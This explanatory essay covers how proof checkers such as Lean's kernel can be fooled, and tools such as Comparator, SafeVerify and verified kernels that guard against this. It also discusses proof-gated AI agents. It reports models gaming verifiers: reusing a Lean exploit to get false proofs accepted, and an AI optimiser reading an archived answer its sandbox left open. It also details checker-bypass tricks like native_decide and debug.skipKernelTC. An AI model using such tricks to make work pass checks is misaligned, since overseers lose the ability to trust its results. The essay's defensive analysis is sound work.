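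Lean's developers fixed the bug, but the model still uses the trick when run on an old version of Lean. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the smaller model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench and examined the axioms behind every proof that compiled. With 32 attempts per problem, they discarded 4 apparent successes from plain sampling and 11 from a tree search. With 128 attempts, they discarded 8 and 19. They don't attribute the higher numbers to the tree search, but more attempts did bring more false successes as well as more real ones. They credit DeepSeek's paper with reporting the exploit.

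Many people said at the time that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker. Rute replied that this would not have been enough, because lean4checker confirms that everything in a compiled file is valid but not that the file contains the theorem, so an empty file would pass.

### Compiled code as evidence

The one-line proof that 1009 is prime made the kernel run a program, `isPrime`. For much larger numbers the kernel is too slow, so users turn to `native_decide` and accept the compiled program's answer. Anyone who believes such a theorem has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

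They also have to trust that each function's compiled version matches its logical definition, and Lean lets users override this. The attribute `implemented_by` tells the compiler to run a different function, usually a faster one:

```
def always (n : Nat) : Bool := true

@[implemented_by always]
def isZero (n : Nat) : Bool := n == 0

theorem a : isZero 1 = true  := by native_decide
theorem b : isZero 1 = false := rfl
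```

For theorem b, the kernel unfolds the definition of `isZero` and finds that 1 is not 0. For theorem a, the machine runs `always`, which returns `true` for every number. Together, a and b prove False.

The "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published used a mismatch that already existed in one of Lean's own string functions. The editor showed the blue check marks of a finished proof, but the axiom report listed a fourth entry after the standard three, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Adamczewski and Bloom give a different name, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, for the axiom that `native_decide` adds. A checker that looks for forbidden names would need to know both, while one that permits only the standard three axioms rejects either.

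The same gap affects proofs about programs written in Lean. In Rute's thread, Niels Voss imagined a homework assignment to write a program that, given n, returns a prime larger than n, along with a proof that it does. A lazy student can prove that such a function exists without saying how to compute it, then use Lean's keyword for possibly non-terminating definitions to write a program that loops forever. Lean accepts the program as having the required type, which includes the proof, even though the program never returns anything. Voss warned against trusting proofs about compiled Lean programs, especially when someone might be cheating. He estimated that Lean contains hundreds of replacements like `implemented_by`, and the axiom report does not track them.

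### Code that runs beside the kernel

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, so compiling it runs whatever code its author put there, in the same process as the kernel and with access to the same memory. Voss noted that a Lean file could contain a virus or alter the installed copy of Lean under the pretext of repairing it.

Simpler attacks skip the kernel. The option `debug.skipKernelTC` turns off its check, and a metaprogram can add a declaration directly to Lean's environment, the record of everything proved so far, without calling the kernel. The LCF equivalent would be a script that builds a `thm` with `Obj.magic`. Lean's developers intended these features for debugging and building tools, and nobody uses them by accident. But a search program that keeps whatever gets accepted could find them, and Rute expected that a model which discovered the option during training would soon do nothing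 but use it.

### SafeVerify and Comparator

The remedy is to check the submission somewhere its author does not control, against a statement its author did not write. A forum user, GasStationManager, wrote a tool for this, SafeVerify, before there was an official one. It takes a compiled reference file, in which `sorry` stands in for each missing proof, and the compiled submission. According to *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), SafeVerify requires every target theorem to be present with the same name and type, and the definitions to match. It also replays the submission through a fresh kernel and allows only the three standard axioms. In May 2025 Carneiro spotted a weakness in SafeVerify, which trusted any other file that the submission imported.

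The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, now maintains its own tool, Comparator. Adamczewski and Bloom describe how it works:

1. Somebody the user trusts writes the statement in Lean, with its definitions.
2. Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission separately. It does this inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, where code in the submission can write to very few places. It works out the verdict outside the sandbox.
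3. It compares the submitted theorem with the trusted one, and then compares every definition that the statement depends on. They must be identical.
4. It collects the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the user has not permitted.
5. It replays the whole submission through the kernel from the beginning and ignores whatever happened when the author compiled it.

Applied to the cases above, it gives these results:

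| Submission | Result |
|---|---|
| `1 + 0 = 0` with + redefined as multiplication | Rejected at step 3, because the trusted statement uses ordinary addition |
| An unfinished proof with a hidden placeholder | Rejected at step 3 if the theorem is missing, or at step 4 because of `sorryAx` |
| Fermat's Last Theorem by `native_decide` | Rejected at step 4, because of the fourth axiom |
| A declaration added without the kernel's approval | Rejected at step 5 if its proof is invalid |
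| A contradictory assumption in the trusted statement | Accepted |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` bug among the problems that Comparator does not address. That seems to be a mistake, since Comparator requires the theorem to be present and replays its proof.

Comparator still depends on the kernel, its own code and the sandbox, so it can accept a false proof that exploits a kernel bug like the one behind the false Collatz proof. It also depends on the trusted statement being written correctly. Comparator and SafeVerify mostly agree. Adamczewski used SafeVerify to score Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and SafeVerify accepted 147 solutions. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, for a total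 of 144. Another AI system wrote the statements, and Adamczewski did not review them and thinks some are probably wrong.

The statements in FrontierMath Erdős were prepared with more care. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and a model solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Fifty of the statements come from a public library of formalised problems that Google DeepMind maintains. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose the version there that best represented each question. An AI system drafted the other 18 statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. One famous problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes three conjectures, one for each number.

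The model works in a container, an isolated software environment with no network access, where it can run any command. It could tamper with its own copy of Lean, but this would achieve nothing, because only the text of its proof leaves the container. Comparator then checks that text in a second container with a clean copy of Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models solved nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom think that these scores may substantially understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Accepting only formal proofs therefore errs on the side of rejecting correct arguments.

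## Independent checkers and checkers proved correct

Comparator and similar tools rely on a kernel to accept or reject each proof, so someone has to check the kernel too. People can write several kernels and run each proof through all of them, or prove one kernel correct in a proof assistant.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean can export a compiled proof to a file that contains only declarations, with no metaprograms to run. Any program that implements Lean's logic can then check the file. The best-known such checkers are Bailey's nanoda and Carneiro's lean4lean.

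The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, runs such checkers on a common set of exported files. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, counting the official kernel and several variants of the same programs. Their languages include C++, Haskell and COBOL, and one runs in the typesetting system TeX. Of the test files, 97 contain an invalid proof and 150 contain only valid ones. The largest valid file is the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, at 5.9 gigabytes. Another 30 files cover corner cases with no agreed answer. A checker may decline a file that uses a feature it doesn't support. The site ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

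Many of the invalid files come from real bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes one that nanoda used to accept. An exported file lists the computation rules of each recursor, and a checker should work out the rules for itself and compare. Nanoda accidentally compared the rules in the file with themselves, so any rules passed. The test file gives the natural numbers a recursor that always returns the result for zero. Addition shows what goes wrong:

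1. Lean defines m + n by recursion on n, starting from m + 0 = m. With the bad rule, m + 1 computes to m for an unknown m, so `rfl` proves m + 1 = m for every m.
2. Put 1 for m. This gives 1 + 1 = 1.
3. For known numbers the checker uses its fast built-in arithmetic, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.
4. So 1 = 2, and False follows.

In June the suite had 49 invalid proofs, about half the number it had in November. Here are some of the November results, with times for Mathlib that the Arena calculates from instruction counts:

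| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid proofs: accepted / rejected / declined | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 17.0 min |
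| con-ron | Rust | 94 / 0 / 3 | 144 / 0 / 6 | 9.6 min |
| ind-models | Lean | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 36.0 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | Not completed |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 91 / 6 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | Not completed |

Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid proof. Lean4lean accepts none, but it rejects seven valid files, including a 1.5-gigabyte one named navier-stokes-euler. These rejections inconvenience users but don't let invalid proofs through.

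Developers can download the tests and fix their checkers until they pass, so a perfect score shows only that a checker no longer has the bugs people know about.

### Why checkers fail together

In March 2026 de Moura claimed that some independent kernel had caught every bug in Lean. In June Lean published slides stating that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs neither would catch alone.

The summer's bugs did not quite refute de Moura. Nanoda checked the phantom parameters that the official kernel and lean4lean skipped, and the developers believe that lean4lean lacked the fault that nanoda shared with the official kernel. For these bugs, at least, some checker would always have rejected the bad proof, though not always the same one. A reader with one extra checker would sometimes have had the wrong one, and a reader with an old copy of nanoda would have accepted the false disproof of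 the Collatz conjecture.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper that Pollack answered, treat that episode as proof that independent checking failed. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's mistake. That explanation fits the August bug, which was the same in both kernels. But the Collatz proof needed two unrelated faults, one in each kernel, so it shows a different weakness, that a proposer can combine faults.

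Shared mistakes are still common, partly because the checkers have no complete written standard to follow. Carneiro's full description of the logic was for Lean 3, and for Lean 4 the official kernel's behaviour often serves as the definition. The Arena has 30 corner cases where this leaves the right answer in doubt. In one, the official kernel rejects a file that nano-lean accepts, and the Arena allows either answer because nobody knows how to derive False from the difference.

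The Arena also offers direct evidence that separate programmers make the same mistake. Six entries, written in Rust, Fortran, C++, Lean and Vow, accept the same invalid file, whose name suggests a fault in the computation rules for nested inductive types. Two pairs of these entries share a name, so the six probably come from four projects, which is still a lot for one mistake.

Some checkers are also adapted from others. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes Carneiro's program as derived directly from the C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". Sonanoda is a modified version of nanoda, while Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* advertises that the Rust checker kiota is not. The external checkers also depend on the program that writes the exported file. If it left something out, they would all check the same incomplete file.

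AI agents have made new checkers much easier to write. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, an agent running Claude Code wrote that whole kernel in Vow, a language intended for such agents. The kernel accepts two invalid proofs, and at least one other checker in the arena also accepts each of them. If a few AI models write most of the checkers, their mistakes may be more alike than people's would be, even if the checkers are in different languages. A dozen such checkers could then give little more assurance than two or three.

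### Checking a proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, the day he and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one particular line. It implies that prime numbers are distributed about as regularly as they could be.

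Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code, but no ordinary paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He admits that he does not yet understand all of the arguments.

Checking the statement was easy this time because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib well before anyone had a proof. Nobody had to judge a statement written by the same people or AI model as the proof. The checkers only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's, and they did this with two separate comparison tools, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

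The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, backed by the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, expressing "full confidence" in the proof and certifying both the statement and the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party programs among the checkers they used. The communities ran these checkers on an exported copy so that code hidden in Alpöge's source files could not interfere.

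The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a record of his own checks. He compiled all the files, replayed them through Lean's kernel, and found that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the export in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean reached a limit on the number of computation steps in five of the files and accepted them once he raised the limit. A limit of this kind may also explain why lean4lean rejects some valid files in the Arena. Sutherland also tried to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good way to expose a definition that doesn't mean what it should. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

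Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concluded that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argued that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The bug that nanoda shared in August makes this less reassuring.

A better reason for confidence in Alpöge's proof is that no report from the days after the announcement mentions anyone reducing it to a short proof of False. Someone who exploits a kernel bug can prove anything in a short file, and Gopinathan took only three days to reduce Kumar's Collatz proof to a short proof of False. If Alpöge's proof depended on a bug, people could in principle do the same to it, and they have a strong incentive to try. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof, written without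 AI, may provide a different kind of check, but other mathematicians are still reading it.

On 22 November the Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved, as its waiting period requires.

OpenAI's October mathematical manuscripts received much less checking. About 720 came out together, and DeMillo and Lipton count 162 with Lean verification. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean versions lists its own review status as unchecked. One entry is a weaker statement related to the Riemann Hypothesis. Even if a kernel accepts every file, somebody still has to read the statements.

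### Proving a checker correct

A proof about a kernel can cover the consistency of the logic, the source code that implements it, and the compiled machine code. Most projects cover only some of these. In 2006, Harrison made the first serious attempt to verify HOL Light's kernel, using HOL Light itself. He verified a detailed model of the kernel's OCaml code, except for the functions that define new constants and types. He also proved that the logic without the axiom of infinity is consistent. For the full logic, he had to add an axiom that gave him a larger collection of sets.

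Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented in 2022, covers all three. It is a copy of HOL Light written in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler was proved correct in HOL4. They proved that every fact the running machine code outputs as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic. The proof also covers the scripts that users type in, since Candle compiles them with the same verified compiler while it runs. So no script can forge a theorem in Candle the way one can in HOL Light with `Obj.magic`. Candle's developers later proved a fast computation procedure correct and added it to the kernel, which is the intermediate design proposed in the argument over Paulson's post.

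MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, does something similar for Rocq's more complicated logic. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* describes a type checker proved to accept exactly the expressions the rules allow. The project also verified erasure, the step that removes proofs and types from a program before it runs. The verified checker is a separate program, so the theorem does not cover the OCaml kernel that Rocq users normally run.

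| Project | What it proves | Down to which level | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light in HOL Light | The rules never yield False | A model of the kernel's source code, without definitions | None if the logic lacks the axiom of infinity; otherwise a larger collection of sets |
| Candle | Every theorem it outputs is valid | Machine code | A set theory large enough to interpret higher-order logic |
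| MetaRocq | The checker accepts exactly what the rules allow | A function in Rocq, with verified erasure | Computation in the logic always ends |
| lean4lean | Parts of the checker follow the rules | Lean source code | Unfinished; the consistency proof on paper assumes very large infinite sets |

Lean4lean is the furthest from completion. In January 2025 Broekhoff listed eight stages in verifying Lean and placed Lean4lean at the fifth, a kernel written in Lean. The remaining stages are a formal version of the type theory, a proof that the kernel follows it, and a machine-checked proof that the theory is consistent. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) still described the soundness proof as not formalised.

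Judging by its name, Breitner's lean-inductive-models (the Arena's "ind-models") probably takes a different approach. It seems to build an ordinary mathematical object for each inductive type and show that the object obeys the recursor's rules, so that nobody has to trust the code that generated those rules. Such a tool doesn't have to be proved correct itself, because it produces new evidence for each definition, as a tactic produces a proof for each goal.

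### What Gödel's theorem allows

Every complete proof in the table needs an extra assumption or leaves part of the logic out. The reason is Gödel's result that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, known as his second incompleteness theorem. For a system S, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Number all proofs and statements, as Harrison did with Proves(m, n). "S is consistent" then becomes a claim about numbers: no m is the number of a proof of False.
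2. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when S has no proof of G.
3. Suppose S proves G. Anyone can check that proof by calculation, and S can do the calculation too, so S also proves "G has a proof". That is the negation of G, which makes S inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G.
4. S can carry out step 3 itself, so it proves "if S is consistent, then G".
5. If S also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G. By step 3, it would then be inconsistent.

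Suppose a checker accepts every proof in S. If S proved that this checker never accepts a proof of False, S would have proved its own consistency. The proof therefore has to be done in a stronger system, or the checker has to cover only part of S. Lean can easily prove the consistency of weaker systems. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) presents a Lean proof that ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent.

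Gödel's theorem does not directly forbid a proof in S that a kernel accepts only what the rules allow, because that claim leaves open whether the rules are consistent. The theorem still limits what MetaRocq can prove. Its checker has to compute, and Rocq only accepts functions that always finish, so its developers needed to know that computation in Rocq's logic always ends. That implies consistency, because a proof of False would compute to a simplest form, and no simplest form proves False. The developers therefore assume as an axiom that computation always ends.

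The same axiom would be false for Lean. Broekhoff presents an example by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand in which computation never ends in a logic with Lean's form of proof irrelevance. Carneiro's consistency proof instead interprets Lean's types as sets. It needs inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that the usual ways of building sets from smaller ones never reach them. Each of Lean's universes requires another inaccessible cardinal, so the proof assumes that, for every n, at least n exist. Carneiro showed that this is the least one can assume, because Lean can construct models of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals for every n.

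Consistency alone is not enough reason to trust a logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) gives the example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is this theory, by Gödel's theorem, but nobody should believe a statement because the theory proves it. The paper therefore proves that a statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of them, is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The Riemann Hypothesis has an equivalent form in that language, so a mathematician who accepts these cardinals can accept a Lean proof or disproof of it, provided that the kernel works.

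Kang and Kim require a consistent system that is fixed before the proof, because anyone allowed to choose the system afterwards can pick one that proves whatever they like.

Mint, citing the joint statement, reports that con-leche and con-ron both have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and presents this as an answer to worries about Lean's underlying logic. A proof in Lean cannot settle those worries alone. If "incorrect" means "not allowed by Lean's rules", the theorem shows only that the code follows the rules, and the logic could still be flawed. If it means "false", the proof must assume something that Lean cannot prove, or the checker must accept only part of Lean's logic. Accepting only part may be a minor restriction in practice, because a single proof uses only finitely many universes, and for any fixed number of them Lean should be able to prove that the corresponding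 part of its logic is consistent.

Verifying a kernel is useful even if the result rests on an assumption at least as strong as the thing in doubt, because few of the bugs that people have found lie in the mathematics. Most are missing checks and confused variables, and assumptions about large cardinals don't make up for such errors. A correctness proof has to justify every branch of the code, so it gets stuck at a branch that is wrong. MetaRocq's developers found that Coq's official checker was rejecting some expressions that the rules allow, and Coq 8.14 included a fix. Work on lean4lean exposed a soundness bug in the same way.

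### The sceptics' regress

DeMillo and Lipton return to the old objection that every checker needs checking in turn. They argue that a small kernel does not end this regress, and that the machine has only moved the need for trust somewhere else. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, where he showed that a compiler can insert a back door into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. Nobody can then find the back door by reading source code. To believe one of OpenAI's Lean proofs, they argue, a mathematician must trust the language model, its translation into Lean, the kernel, the C++ compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system.

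The first two items don't belong on that list. A kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof or whether its reasoning made sense. People do have to read the translated statement, but that is a separate problem, which Mathlib had solved for the Riemann Hypothesis before the proof existed.

The rest of the list is fair, though some items are more doubtful than others. A back door like Thompson's would have to be in several unrelated compilers and recognise kernels written after those compilers were built. One of the Arena's checkers, con-agua, is written in assembly language and needs no compiler. Candle's theorem reaches machine code, so it removes the compiler from the list, but it requires trusting HOL4 for one proof. The processor must always be trusted, as Pollack accepted.

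The conclusion that the need for trust never disappears is therefore correct, but it applies equally to referees. DeMillo and Lipton would probably agree, since they hold that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, by using and discussing it. Kernels can earn trust in much the same way, as people attack them, rewrite them and compare the results. That process failed to find some serious bugs for years, and the objection to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's website is justified.

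They worry more specifically about a "single point of collapse", in which one false lemma in a shared library undermines every later proof that uses it. Because the proofs are stored, the damage need not last long after somebody finds the bug. The official kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in about half an hour of processor time, and the fastest checker in about a minute, and anything that relied on the bug then fails. Until somebody finds the bug, nothing looks wrong, and few people will read a library of many millions of lines closely enough to become suspicious.

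## Agents that may act only on a checked proof

In an LCF system, a program can do anything except create a theorem, which only the kernel can do. Some researchers want to restrict AI agents in the same way. The agent may plan by any method, but it can act only after a simple checker has accepted a proof that the action meets a stated condition.

### The suggester–verifier design

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early design of this kind, is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the subject because it expected AI systems to improve themselves until they far surpassed people. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. The name "suggester-verifier architecture" seems to come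 from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014).

Their agent has a suggester σ, which is clever but not fully trusted, a verifier that checks proofs in some theory T, such as ZFC set theory, and a fallback policy π, which gives a default action for every observation. After an observation o, the suggester returns either an error or an action a with a proof p. The licensing rule is:

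```
agent(o) = a       if σ(o) = (a, p) and p is a valid proof in T
                   of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π(o))"
         = π(o)    otherwise
```

EU(o, a) is the expected utility of doing a after observing o. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a valid proof that following it has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent never has to calculate EU, because the proof can use the definition of EU.

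If T proves only true statements, the agent therefore never does worse in expectation than its default, because it departs from the default only when T proves the inequality. Any improvement over the default has to come from the suggester. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as the default, since that is unlikely to destroy the world.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, states the rule more generally, with the verifier executing an action if and only if the proof is valid and establishes the appropriate safety property. He also notes that only some safe policies are provably safe, so such an agent will refuse some good actions.

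### A pump with a proof checker

Suppose an AI agent controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. A gauge shows the water level with an error of at most 2 litres, and the tank must not overflow. When the gauge reads 70 and the agent wants to add a litres, the checker demands a proof of this formula:

```
for every x, if 68 ≤ x ≤ 72, then x + a ≤ 100
```

The default is to pump nothing. The suggester proposes 25 litres, with this proof:

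1. x ≤ 72 (assumption)
2. x + 25 ≤ 97 (add 25 to both sides)
3. 97 ≤ 100 (arithmetic)
4. x + 25 ≤ 100 (from lines 2 and 3)

Every line follows from the rules, so the checker starts the pump. Next time the gauge reads 70, the suggester proposes 30 litres:

1. x ≤ 70 (the gauge reads 70)
2. x + 30 ≤ 100 (add 30 to both sides)

The checker rejects the proof at line 1 because the formula lets the suggester assume x ≤ 72 but not x ≤ 70. No valid proof exists, since a tank that really holds 71 litres would overflow. The checker gives the same response whether the suggester forgot the gauge's error or wants to flood the room. It would also reject a harmless 10 litres if the proof were garbled.

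The checker has to write the formula itself, using the amount the pump will deliver. If the suggester wrote the formula, it could prove something about 25 litres and then pump 250, or add the assumption that the tank is empty. Comparator, a Lean tool, guards against the same problem by taking its theorem statements from a trusted file.

Refusals are harmless here only because an idle pump is harmless. If the tank supplied a reactor's cooling water, pumping nothing could be the most dangerous choice, so the designers would have to justify that default separately.

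### When the action is to build a successor

MIRI cared most about agents that can rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent wants to replace itself with a new suggester–verifier agent that uses the same theory T. It needs a proof that the new agent will behave well. The obvious argument, given above, is that the new agent either takes its default action or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good as the default, and that whatever T proves is true.

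The last step fails inside T. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by Martin Löb that strengthens Gödel's. So the agent cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

One might simply give the agent an axiom that lets it trust its successors' proofs. Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong with an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when:

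1. The agent considers not pressing the button now.
2. At the next moment, it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later.
3. It trusts such proofs, so the button gets pressed either way.
4. It therefore has a proof that waiting is fine, and it waits.

The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so no agent ever presses the button. Without the axiom, the agent cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button at once.

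A partial solution uses a sequence of theories. T0 is ZFC, and each later theory adds the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent using T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, but after seven such rewrites only T0 is left. Fallenstein also found an endless sequence in which each theory proves the next one sound, though only for certain statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". Fallenstein and Soares still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

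The pump agent avoids this problem because its condition covers only the next few litres, not its own later decisions. MIRI's researchers did not expect anyone to build their agents as described. Fallenstein and Soares, who review this work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport turned to agents that maximise expected utility, partly because of the obstacle from Löb's theorem.

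### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997) had already done something similar for programs. A computer that receives a program from a stranger publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only its own memory. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program what needs proving, checks the proof, and only then runs the program. If someone changes the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the changed program still obeys the policy.

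A current version of the idea protects Linux. Its core, also called a kernel but unrelated to proof kernels, lets users load small programs known as eBPF programs, for instance to monitor network traffic. A faulty one could compromise the whole machine, so Linux analyses each program first and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that it rejects:

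1. The program has a buffer of 800 bytes. It writes some data at the start, and the number of bytes written, n, is between 0 and 800.
2. It then writes at most 800 − n more bytes, starting at position n. The second write ends at byte n + (800 − n) = 800 at the latest, so it fits.
3. Linux tracks a separate range for each number. It knows that n is between 0 and 800 and that 800 − n is between 0 and 800, but not that the two are related.
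4. It concludes that the second write could end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

A framework called BCF settles such cases with a proof. Linux generates a formula meaning "the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe". An ordinary, untrusted program outside the core searches for a proof that the formula can never be true. For the 800-byte buffer, this proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Linux loads the original program if a checker inside the core finds every step valid.

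### Thirteen bugs in a trusted checker

BCF's checker is about five thousand lines of C, roughly ten times the size of HOL Light's kernel, and nobody had proved it correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while writing a replacement called Keel.

| Cause | Number of bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the checker did not check | 1 | Two rules accepted any equation |
| Rules that are not valid | 6 | A rule about products ignored overflow |
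| Missing checks on what a rule receives | 4 | Rules for true-or-false statements also accepted numbers |
| Memory errors | 2 | A rule wrote past the end of an array |

The overflow bug is the easiest to follow. The rule concerned the comparison y·a < x·a, and replaced it with a formula that has no multiplication: y and x differ, a is not zero, and y < x holds exactly when a is positive. For ordinary integers this is correct. But eight-bit numbers run only from −128 to 127 and then wrap around. Take y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2:

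1. The product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128, and 0 · 2 is 0. Since −128 < 0, the comparison is true.
2. In the replacement formula, 64 < 0 is false while a is positive, so the formula is false.
3. The rule makes a true statement equal to a false one, and False follows.

Cai and colleagues turned this into a 13-step certificate that appears to refute any formula. An attacker could use it to get a dangerous program past the check. When they loaded their forged certificates into a real Linux system, BCF's checker accepted them and Keel rejected them.

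These bugs had caused no trouble with programs not written to exploit them. Systems with BCF's checker and with Keel produced the same results on all 1,588 program files, most of them from real projects, loading 1,226 and rejecting 362. But in the files from BCF's own evaluation, 7.2 per cent of the proof steps had gone unchecked. Those steps happened to be correct, so testing on real programs could not reveal the missing checks.

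Keel consists of a checker written in Lean, which the team proved sound, and about 6,600 lines of C, which they proved to accept only what the Lean version accepts, with a main proof of 52,398 lines connecting the two. They also proved that Keel's running time and memory use grow only in proportion to the size of the input. This matters inside an operating system because an attacker could use a slow check to freeze the machine, whereas Bauer could let a mathematical proof checker run for ever. The team ran Keel on 64 million mutated certificates without a crash, hang or memory leak.

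Anyone who relies on Keel still has to trust, among other things, the C compiler, the small program that prints the C code, and the part of Linux that writes the formula. The team used the AI systems Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and its proofs. They say that correctness does not depend on the AI, because Lean's kernel checked every proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes this design for powerful AI in general. The framework requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling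 harm out.

In the pump example, the world model consists of the gauge's error and the sum x + a, and the specification is "no more than 100 litres". The proposal is to do the same in settings like a power grid or a biology laboratory, where nobody yet has such a model.

Most systems built since then cover small, well-understood settings. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models propose numbers for a spacecraft's control law, together with a certificate that the law works. In one task, docking under a speed limit, the certificate had to guarantee that the manoeuvre finishes within a certain time. A checker using exact fractions tested each docking design, and Lean then checked proofs for the best ones. In another, chasing a moving target, the theorem holds for every thrust the target can use.

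The language model plays no part in the flight. The checker approves a fixed formula once, whereas the suggester–verifier agent needs a new proof for every action.

One experiment by Jain and colleagues suggests that a proof requirement works badly when it is applied only after the search. When the docking search kept certified designs along the way, it found new ones in every run, but without that rule it found none. The researchers then looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers that the search without the rule had produced, and found them for two. Some of the others may work well but have no certificate of the simple form the researchers used. A proposer therefore has to aim for actions it can prove safe, which may mean giving up better ones.

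One AI optimiser in the same project read an old answer from an archive that its sandbox had left accessible. The checker judges a copied design as reliably as any other, but checking the design does not prevent misbehaviour during the search. Jain and colleagues conclude that the method must include isolating the proposer.

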